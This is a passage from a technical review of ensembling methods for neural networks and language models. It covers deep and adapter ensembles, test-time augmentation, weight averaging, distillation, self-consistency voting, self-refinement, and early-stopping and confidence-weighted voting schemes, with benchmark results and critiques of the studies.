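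Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks made them no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong distortion. The results are compatible, since Abe and colleagues deliberately chose a larger network that matched the ensemble. They accept that training such a network "is not always straightforward" and that ensembling is a reliable way to improve on whatever network one has. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that once the memory budget is large enough, several thin networks outperform one wide network that uses the same memory.

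In more recent work on language models, whether an ensemble beats a single larger model seems to depend on whether data or computation is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text but placed no limit on computation. They measured loss as the average −log(probability) the model gave to the actual next token. With well-tuned training, larger models kept improving, but extrapolation suggested that even an infinitely large one would only reach a loss of 3.43. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a lower loss than that. As more such models were added, the ensemble's loss was estimated to approach 3.34.

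The limits are extrapolations from small models, but the group also found a gain in a more practical setting. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained with standard settings on all 73 billion available tokens averaged 39.2%.

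Kim and colleagues also found that the best members for a large ensemble were not the best models individually. The limit fell from 3.34 to 3.27 when each member made more passes over the data with weaker safeguards against overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training set. By Breiman's argument, this could help because overfitting to different details adds variance, which averaging removes.

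When fresh data are plentiful, a single larger model usually outperforms an ensemble of smaller ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles with single models at equal total size or equal training compute, and most ensembles had higher loss, though the gap generally narrowed as models grew. The paper defines an ensemble's spread as the average loss of its members minus the loss of their combined prediction, so the spread measures the gain from ensembling. It shrinks in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 for the public model families fitted. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces the spread by 24–37%. The part of the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid fell faster, by roughly 36–51% for the same increase in size.

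If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually outperform single models that use the same total compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues already found that some ensembles did so on specialised text, such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where members disagreed more. The exact rates depend on an estimate of how predictable text can be in principle, which nobody knows precisely.

Their analysis also shows that disagreement misses errors that all the members share. A member's avoidable loss is the sum of the spread and the ensemble's own avoidable loss, and comparing the members reveals only the spread. Shared errors, which may arise because all the members are too small to represent some pattern, remain in the ensemble's loss.

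### Ensembles of adapters

Few users can afford to pre-train several language models, so the members of most recent ensembles share one pre-trained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pre-trained model and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 adds two thin matrices with about 66,000 weights in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. Ten adapters can share one copy of the large model, but each adapter still needs its own pass through that model at prediction time.

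Older ensemble methods reappear on a smaller scale in ensembles of adapters. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares against a "Deep Ensemble" that averages the predictions of ten independently trained adapters. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) combines five adapters, each trained on a bootstrap resample as in bagging, and also varies their size, learning rate and position in the model. Its experiments don't separate the effect of resampling from that of the other differences. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers adapter ensembles for reward models, which score a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The ensemble provides an uncertainty estimate along with the score.

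Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how much diversity survives when ensemble members share a base model. They trained small character-level models that shared the beginning of their training and then continued separately. A formula fitted to the results predicts that sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the spread that independent models have, and sharing the first 90% removes about 82%. Adapters reduced the spread further. When the models branched after 62.5% of training, pairs of adapters had a quarter to half the spread of pairs in which all the weights kept training. Combined with the formula, this implies that the adapters kept around 8–15% of the spread of independent models.

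*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that the earlier LoRA-Ensemble method keeps much of a deep ensemble's accuracy and calibration while using a fraction of the computing resources. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the LoRA-Ensemble experiments compared adapters with other fine-tuned versions of one shared model, not with separately pre-trained models. Adapters may be a good substitute for repeated fine-tuning, which mostly addresses uncertainty about the new task, but they can do little about mistakes the base model learned in pre-training, because every ensemble member inherits them.

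Training ensemble members to make different predictions doesn't solve the problem either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for similar predictions, the predictions varied more, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation needs only one trained model. It makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and averages the predictions. For photographs, the alterations are usually flips, crops and changes of scale. They are meant to preserve the right answer while changing incidental details that mislead the model. Prompt ensembles apply the same idea to the wording of a question. Consistency regularisation, a training method from computer vision, penalises a network for giving different predictions on altered copies of the same input.

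*Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) examined which predictions change under test-time augmentation. The standard version in the study made 30 copies of each image by combining two flips, five crops and three scales. Overall accuracy nearly always rose, but the procedure also introduced many new errors. When it changed the label a ResNet-18 network gave an ImageNet image, the new label was wrong a little over a third of the time.

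The new errors were systematic. Crops and zooms favour small or off-centre objects, so a picture labelled "palace" could come out as "dome". Size helps distinguish leatherback turtles from terrapins, and changing the scale obscures it. In a data set of flowers, roses gained most because their petals have a distinctive texture that survives cropping. Bougainvilleas lost most, probably because many crops cut out the white stamen that identifies them. Because the alterations themselves cause these errors, adding more crops of the same kind would not remove them.

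Shanmugam and colleagues addressed this by replacing the simple average over copies with a weighted sum. They used labelled images to learn a weight for each alteration, or for each combination of alteration and class. This improved on the original model in all eight of their comparisons and raised accuracy by as much as 2.5%. The method requires labelled examples that resemble the images the model will be used on.

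Without such a check, the procedure can make predictions less accurate. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested it with four network designs on three medical image benchmarks. Standard flips, mild rotations and colour changes consistently lowered accuracy, often by a lot, and the loss grew with the number of copies, up to 100. The paper attributes the loss to batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales signals using averages recorded in training. The altered images no longer matched those averages, which shifted predictions in a consistent direction.

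Text can show the opposite pattern, where a few altered copies help but one does not. In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022), replacing a text with a single altered copy introduced more errors than it corrected, but averaging over four copies improved accuracy. The suggested reason is that corrections tend to agree across copies, while new errors vary. Where that holds, averaging works like a vote on an easy question, but in the medical images the new errors agreed with each other.

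### Averaging weights and distilling an ensemble

Weight averaging is one of two techniques that try to keep the gain from an ensemble while running only one model. It combines the models before they make any predictions. *Model soups* (2022) fine-tuned a model several times and averaged each weight across the resulting models, instead of keeping only the best one. The averaged model was often better than the best individual model and took no more compute to run.

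Averaging weights generally fails for models trained from different random starts. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by each of two internal weights, multiplies each result by a corresponding output weight, and adds the products. With internal weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), it returns twice the input. Swapping the two units changes both pairs to (−1, 1), but the network still returns twice the input. Averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always returns zero.

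*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier findings that runs which share the first part of their training can end up in the same valley of the loss landscape. When they do, every point on the straight line between them has low loss, including their average. But the shared training that makes weight averaging possible also makes the models' errors more alike, which limits how well it can replace ensembling. Fort and colleagues found that the two methods complement each other, because averaging weights finds a better point within each valley, while averaging predictions combines models from different valleys.

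Distillation has no such restriction. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised it in 2015, and it trains one new network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble, the teacher. In the usual form, the student learns from the teacher's averaged probabilities p̄ instead of simple right-or-wrong labels, by minimising

−Σ p̄(y | x) log q(y | x)

where q is the student's prediction for input x and the sum runs over the possible answers y. If the ensemble gives 70% to "cat" and 25% to "fox", the student learns that the picture looks somewhat like a fox, which the label "cat" would not convey.

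Kim and colleagues used a simpler version for language models. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a student model, the size of one member, from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original data. The best ordinary model of this size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the improvement and needed an eighth of the compute to run. The student matched an ensemble of four. Even a student trained on text from a single teacher of its own size did better than that teacher, provided the original data stayed in the mixture.

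The student can learn to give lower probabilities where the eight members disagreed, but a user can no longer compare their separate answers. The student also learns from the ensemble's outputs, including errors that all eight members share.

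## Self-consistency: majority voting over samples from one model

Self-consistency takes a majority vote over answers sampled from one model, without further training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a replacement for greedy decoding. They expected it to work because a problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to produce many different wrong answers.

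### The procedure

In one of their examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. In one sampled chain of reasoning, it subtracted both distances from 60, and in another it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Both chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles.

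The full procedure has five steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the model n times at a temperature above zero, and let it reason before answering.
2. Extract the final answer from each output, for example the number after "The answer is".
3. Normalise the answers, so that different ways of writing the same value count as one.
4. Return the most frequent answer. In symbols, this is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the answer from sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.
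5. If several answers tie for first place, apply a rule fixed in advance, such as picking one at random or taking whichever appeared first.

Suppose four samples on the bike problem end in "25 miles", "25", "25.0" and "40", and a fifth reaches its length limit before giving an answer. Comparing the raw text gives a four-way tie, but after normalisation 25 wins three votes to one. The tie rule matters most in small votes. If ties go to the earlier answer, a vote between two samples always returns the first one, so the second sample never changes the result.

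Voting also needs samples that differ. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and found that the exact sampling settings made little difference. Beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random, worked less well because its outputs were too alike. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, voting over ten chains from the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 gave 21.2% accuracy with beam search and 25.3% with sampling.

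### The original results

The main experiments compared a vote over 40 samples with one greedy answer. These are the results for PaLM-540B:

| Benchmark | Content | Greedy answer | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 75.3% | 81.6% |
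| ARC-Challenge | School science | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 79.0% | 80.7% |

The gains were smaller on the last three benchmarks, which test commonsense reasoning and knowledge. Weak models also gained less. On GSM8K, UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, as expected of a model whose most frequent answer is seldom right. In most cases, most of the improvement came from the first five or ten samples.

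Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to outputs to which the model assigned higher probability. When they weighted each output by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% with an unweighted vote. The weighting made little difference because the weights were nearly equal for correct and incorrect reasoning.

Weighting by the probability of the whole text was much worse, at 59.9%. This probability shrinks quickly with length. If every token had probability 0.9, a 50-token chain would count about 190 times as much as a 100-token one, and a single short chain could decide the vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, data set and model, and none reliably beat the plain count.

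### Voting on free-form text

Majority voting only works if a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Two good summaries of an article will rarely share a sentence, so each summary would get only one vote. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-consistency could extend to such text if there were a good way to measure whether two outputs agree.

In universal self-consistency, which Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model reads all the samples in a single prompt and picks the one most consistent with the rest. This takes only one extra call, but the prompt gets longer with every sample.

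The alternative is to cluster the outputs by meaning and return one from the largest cluster. A common test groups two outputs if each implies the other, which a separate entailment model can judge. Comparing every pair takes 45 checks for ten samples and 780 for forty. The result can depend on the clustering rule. If three outputs date an event to "around 1900", "1902" and "about 1905", the second may match both of the others even though they don't match each other.

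Letting a model choose among its own solutions can lose much of the benefit of majority voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics problems, where both can be used. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes each wrote eight solutions per problem and then picked the one most likely to be correct. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, majority voting over the same eight answers was better by 5 to 17 percentage points. The smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time. At 7 billion parameters, voting was only 1 to 2 points better, too little to distinguish from chance with 150 questions per benchmark. The prompt asked for the correct solution, not the most consistent one, so these results are only indirect evidence about universal self-consistency.

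More capable models seem to choose among their own answers about as well as a majority vote does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive reasoning models each write three answers to hard competition problems. The models' own choices were right in 186 of 292 cases and a majority vote in 182, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting saved 12–21% of the cost because it didn't need an extra call to the model to choose an answer.

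Computer programs allow a better option than either, because they can be run and tested. Yang and colleagues got 453 correct programs out of 500 by choosing whichever candidate passed the most example tests supplied with the task. Letting the model choose from the same candidates gave 437 correct programs, even with a fallback for cases where it failed to name one.

### What voting adds to recent models

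Voting can correct few errors on benchmarks that recent models nearly always get right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 20 samples raised the smaller Flash-Lite model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and used roughly 20 times the tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, a small gain that still removed four-fifths of its errors.

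A revised version of Loo's paper, based on the same data, reaches the harsher conclusion that voting can make capable models worse. The evidence is that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and dipped slightly beyond fifteen. The dip may be noise, since one changed answer out of 250 moves the score by 0.4 points and Loo reports no significance tests. It may also come from using a model to select the final answer. A few wrong answers can't outvote a large majority in a simple count, but they might lead a model that has to read 20 solutions to choose wrongly.

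Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used a simple count with four models on 100 GSM8K problems:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Mehta concludes that voting helps GPT-5.2 and harms Claude, which supposedly overthinks easy problems. Only GPT-5.2's gain at five samples is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and that is before correcting for the eight comparisons. Claude's decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.581).

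The starting scores also look too low. In Mirzaei's tests, single samples from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, were right on 90% of GSM8K problems. Mehta cut outputs off at 1,024 tokens and didn't check whether truncated or misread answers caused the errors. If such answers did cause errors, some of GPT-5.2's gain came from repairing extraction failures, not mistakes in reasoning.

Mehta also measured the share of samples whose answer differs from the one the model gives without reasoning, and the results raise the same doubt. Drawing more samples shouldn't change this share on average, but for Claude it rose from 27% with one sample to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with twenty. Something besides the number of samples probably differed between the runs.

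Larger tests suggest that voting does little for strong models because their samples nearly always agree. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 89–95% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, and that their wrong answers were usually unanimous too. For GPT-5, a five-sample vote corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, a gain of 1.7 points. Small models were unanimous on only 35–45% of questions and gained 3.9–4.9 points. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

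Agreement was even higher in a study by Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 profiles of respondents to US election surveys and asked how each person had voted. For 99.3–99.6% of respondents, it gave the same answer in all five runs at temperature 0.7, so majority voting could change almost no answers and left the errors for racial and ethnic groups statistically the same. Claude also underestimated the Democratic vote among men by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points in all three elections. The task called for a short answer instead of step-by-step reasoning, which gives the samples less opportunity to differ.

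Reasoning can make a model's errors more uniform, and matching wrong answers are harder to outvote. Althoubi compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On questions with no fixed list of options, the models also produced only 43–65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off.

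Voting can still help on problems that a model finds hard. On Yang and colleagues' competition problems, the five inexpensive models were right in 173 of 300 cases with single answers and 182 with three-way votes. For the best of these models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, voting raised the score from 46 to 50 out of 60 and the cost from 5.1 to 14.4 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57 with single answers, at 10.3 cents per problem. Voting with DeepSeek was cheaper than a single Opus answer only at DeepSeek's off-peak price, which was about half as much.

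### Repeated sampling or self-refinement

A model can write one answer, criticise it and revise it, instead of writing several independent answers. In Self-Refine, the best-known method of this kind, the same model does all three. Comparing the revised answer with a single unrevised one is misleading, because the critiques and revisions use extra tokens, which the model could have used to write more answers for a vote.

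Mirzaei therefore compared methods at equal token counts. Each Qwen2.5 model generated 16 solutions to each of 150 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 problems. Mirzaei took votes over random subsets of these solutions to get a curve of accuracy against tokens, then used it to estimate how accurate voting would have been with the same number of tokens as any other method. Self-Refine ran for three rounds, which took seven calls to the model.

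| Model and benchmark | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine used about five or six times as many tokens as the single greedy answer, but its accuracy was exactly the same in five of the six settings. Voting was more accurate in all six, significantly so in three. Mirzaei tested seven methods, including debates between copies of the model. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten of them the other method was reliably worse, though only two of those ten results remain significant after correcting for all 36 tests.

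Reflexion, a method in which the model tries again if it judges its answer wrong, shows how such a comparison can mislead. The smallest model judged all its answers correct and never tried again. Reflexion looked efficient on that model only because the model answered each question once.

The 1,024-token limit on each output explains some of voting's lead. It cut off many long MATH-500 solutions, which can ruin a single answer, but voting can still work if only some samples finish. Among the problems that every method completed, Self-Refine's deficit on the 7B model shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant. Self-refinement may also do better on essays and other open-ended work. Its developers mainly intended it for such tasks, which have no simple voting method to compare it with.

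Other results also show little gain from refinement. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that one to three rounds brought small gains for the computation they used. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a 64-sample vote raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 50.0 to 52.2 and one round of reflection left it at 50.1, but the vote used far more computation. However, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Sharma and Chopra argued in 2025 that combining the two approaches, by voting over successively refined answers and giving more weight to the confident ones, outperforms ordinary voting with equal computation.

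Repeated sampling is also faster when the samples run in parallel, whereas each round of refinement has to wait for the one before.

### When voting makes the answer worse

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its expected accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this drop, known as backfire, occurs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama, but it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

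Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and publicly registered a prediction that at least a third of the other 151 would get worse. The actual rates were 60.3% and 65.6%. On those 151 questions, however, Qwen's average accuracy was 0.318 with or without voting, so its overall gain came entirely from the first 47.

The average can rise because the losses are mostly smaller than the gains. Suppose 15% of a model's samples are right on six of ten questions, and 65% are right on the other four. A vote over many samples lowers accuracy to zero on the six and raises it to 100% on the four. Average accuracy rises from 35% to 40%, even though most of the questions got worse. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss for Qwen was 47 percentage points and the largest gain was 66.

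The high backfire rates mostly reflect how hard the benchmark is for these models. When all 64 samples vote, a question counts as backfire if the vote is wrong but at least one sample was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, so its rate of 56.6% is close to the maximum possible. A model whose votes were right on 95% of questions could have a rate of at most 5%. For someone who only wants as many right answers as possible, voting is still slightly better than taking one sample.

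Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of votes for each question, with the answers known, would raise Qwen's accuracy to 0.486. That figure is partly inflated because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to score the result. A more realistic estimate is 10 to 12 points above single-sample accuracy.

Bahuguna tried to capture this gain with two gates, or rules for deciding when to take the full vote. The agreement gate drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. With this gate, Qwen scored 0.368, compared with 0.369 when it always used 64 samples. The gate used 37% fewer samples but didn't improve accuracy, and was unlikely to, because a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer when six of eight samples agree. Agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was right. When at least 75%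 of all a model's samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

The second gate used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. It drew four samples and returned their most common answer if the average entropy was low. Its accuracy was also within 0.002 of always voting over 64 samples. Bahuguna later found that the average covered about 600 tokens and only one of them was the answer, so it mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

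Measuring confidence at the answer itself didn't solve the problem. Even when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one, apparently because the reasoning had already settled the answer. Among samples for the same question, confidence was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

The first version of the paper said both gates failed because confidence was unrelated to correctness. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that explanation and leaves the agreement gate's failure unexplained. The workshop reviewers who accepted the paper saw only the first version. The results cover only two small models and one benchmark, and Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but couldn't get usable results within the budget.

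Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, looked for the same problem in even smaller models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They ran each model at ordinary precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. A five-sample vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3–10.5% of problems, and a wrong one with a correct one on 4–12.5%. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 3 points for the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500. These figures come from one run per setting, so they include chance errors from sampling as well as backfire in the strict sense.

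Most of the harmful votes were very close. Across the models, the winner got no more than two of the five votes in 80–90% of the harmful votes, and the right answer was among the losing answers in 42–67% of them. The ordinary Qwen model gave an average of 3.8 different answers per five samples. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious remedy, but they didn't test a larger vote. It might reverse some of these errors, because a two-vote win is weak evidence of which answer the model gives most often.

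They did test whether they could predict from the greedy answer when a vote was worth taking. Their gates used the model's token probabilities and, in most cases, simple prompt features such as length. The best gates skipped 45–99% of the votes and cut computation by 36–79%. They kept about 98% of voting's accuracy, but this estimate rests on so few right answers that the true figure could be as low as 76–86%. For the compressed Qwen model, the best gate skipped nearly every vote.

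## Using agreement to stop sampling early, weight votes or decline to answer

A vote with a fixed number of samples uses as much compute when every sample agrees as when the samples split. The winning answer alone also doesn't show whether it won by 40 votes to 0 or by 14 to 13. A system that keeps the full count can stop sampling once the winner is clear, give some votes more weight than others, and decline to answer when there is no clear winner.

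### Stopping when the winner is clear

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time. After each sample, it estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up. It stops when this estimate passes 95% or when it reaches a maximum number of samples, usually 40.

Suppose the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. If every split of probability between the two was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the leader is truly ahead is

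P = Σₖ C(N, k) / 2ᴺ, for k from 0 to v₁, where N = v₁ + v₂ + 1

If the first five votes all agree, P is 63/64, or 98%, which is above the 95% needed to stop. Sampling would already have stopped after four votes, at 97%. If the leader has three of the five votes and a single rival has the other two, P is only 42/64, or 66%, so sampling continues. The leader would then need to win all of the next five votes for P to pass 95%.

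On mathematics benchmarks, Adaptive-Consistency used an average of 13.8 samples instead of 40, and its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.2% using all 40. The reduction depends on how often a model's answers agree. With a maximum of 40 samples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10.0 on average and Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, needed 21.7.

The 95% threshold concerns whether an answer is the model's most common one, not whether it is correct. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, sampling stops after four votes, the minimum. The rule can also stop too soon by chance. When two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the less common one receives all of the first four votes 2.6% of the time, and sampling can also stop on it later.

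Drawing samples one at a time is slow, and each new request may mean paying for the prompt again. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) proposes drawing samples in small batches and stopping when all the answers in a batch agree. This rule needs no probability threshold, but it can be too strict. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found that when a model gave varied wrong answers, the batch rule stopped much later than Adaptive-Consistency or not at all.

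### Dividing a budget among questions

How much early stopping can save depends on how close the votes are. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe closeness by a margin,

m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. With n samples, the chance of missing the modal answer shrinks roughly like exp(−mn) or faster. A question with an 80–20 split has a margin of 0.20 and one with a 60–40 split has a margin of 0.02, so the closer question needs about ten times as many samples.

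Sampling error therefore falls exponentially on any one question, but its average over a benchmark falls much more slowly, because questions with near-tied answers account for a growing share of the remaining error. If the gaps between √p₁ and √p₂ are spread evenly near zero, the average falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Feng and colleagues observed power laws of this kind on benchmarks when they kept only questions whose modal answer was right. On multiple-choice benchmarks with all questions included, error often rose and fell as the number of votes grew.

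Under the same assumptions, someone who knew every margin in advance could make the average error fall in proportion to 1/n. The best plan would give no samples to the closest near-ties, because those samples would reduce the average error more elsewhere.

Nobody knows the margins in advance, so Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, works from the votes as they come in. The user sets a total number of samples for a batch of questions, and Blend-ASC gives each new sample to the question whose leading answer looks least secure. It ranks the questions mostly by Adaptive-Consistency's estimate at first, then gradually shifts towards a stricter test that is provably optimal when the number of samples is large.

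At temperature 0.8, Blend-ASC matched a 64-sample vote with 6 to 26 samples per question, depending on the model and benchmark. It reduced the number of samples 6.8-fold on average, compared with 5.9-fold for a version of Adaptive-Consistency adapted to a shared budget. At temperature 1.0, Blend-ASC's reduction was only 3.1-fold. Feng and colleagues simulated these votes from 100 stored outputs per question and used only questions whose most common answer was correct. The reductions therefore show how quickly the method finds the most common answer. On questions where that answer is wrong, the method would reach a wrong answer sooner.

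A system that receives questions one at a time can't move samples between them. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) instead stops sampling each question when there is strong enough evidence that the leading answer would win an unlimited vote. The calculation compares the leading answer with every other answer and reserves some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. On MATH-500 with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples matched a fixed vote of ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote of a hundred. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the rule mostly stops early on easy problems, which tend to have short solutions.

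To compare stopping rules on stored outputs, developers need a record of the answers, not just of which outputs were correct. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with 20 stored outputs, eight of them correct. A vote over nine of these outputs, drawn at random, is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong outputs all give the same answer and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

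### Giving some votes more weight

A weighted vote returns the answer a with the largest total

V(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where cᵢ is a confidence score for sample i. The score can come from the model's token probabilities or from a prompt that asks the model to rate its own solution. If three samples answer 40 with a confidence of 0.2 each and two answer 25 with a confidence of 0.9 each, 25 wins by 1.8 to 0.6.

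Unlike extra samples, weights can change which answer wins an unlimited vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a sample is right with probability p, and right samples carry w times as much weight as wrong ones on average. The right answer wins in the long run if pw > 1 − p, or equivalently if

p > 1 / (1 + w)

The right answer needs just over a third of the samples to win when w is 2, but more than two-thirds when the model is more confident in its mistakes and w is ½. Weights therefore help only if the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question.

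In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested weighted voting on nine open models and four benchmarks. Their method, CISC, uses a softmax to turn the confidence scores for each question into vote weights. The softmax temperature controls how much the weights differ.

The most useful score was P(True). To get it, the researchers prompted the model to judge its solution as 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), then recorded the probability it gave to 1. This adds about 20 tokens of prompt and one token of output per sample. On average, ten votes weighted by P(True) were as accurate as 18.6 ordinary votes, which is 46% fewer samples. When both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by only about 1% in relative terms.

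| Confidence score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Right answer scored higher than wrong one | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model's rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the text, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score saved the fewest samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. The model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer on the easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on the hard ones. But all the samples for a given question then have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the vote. Weighted voting depends on scoring right answers above wrong answers to the same question, and the third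 column of the table shows how often each score does this. Chance is 50%, so even P(True) separates them only modestly. Althoubi's finding that no weighting method reliably beat a plain count suggests that the gains may not carry over to every model.

### Filtering out unconfident solutions

DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced, takes its scores from token probabilities. The confidence at each token is

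C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens. This is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while an even split gives 0.7. Averaging over a whole solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong, so DeepConf looks at windows of about 2,000 tokens. It scores a solution by its least confident windows or by its ending.

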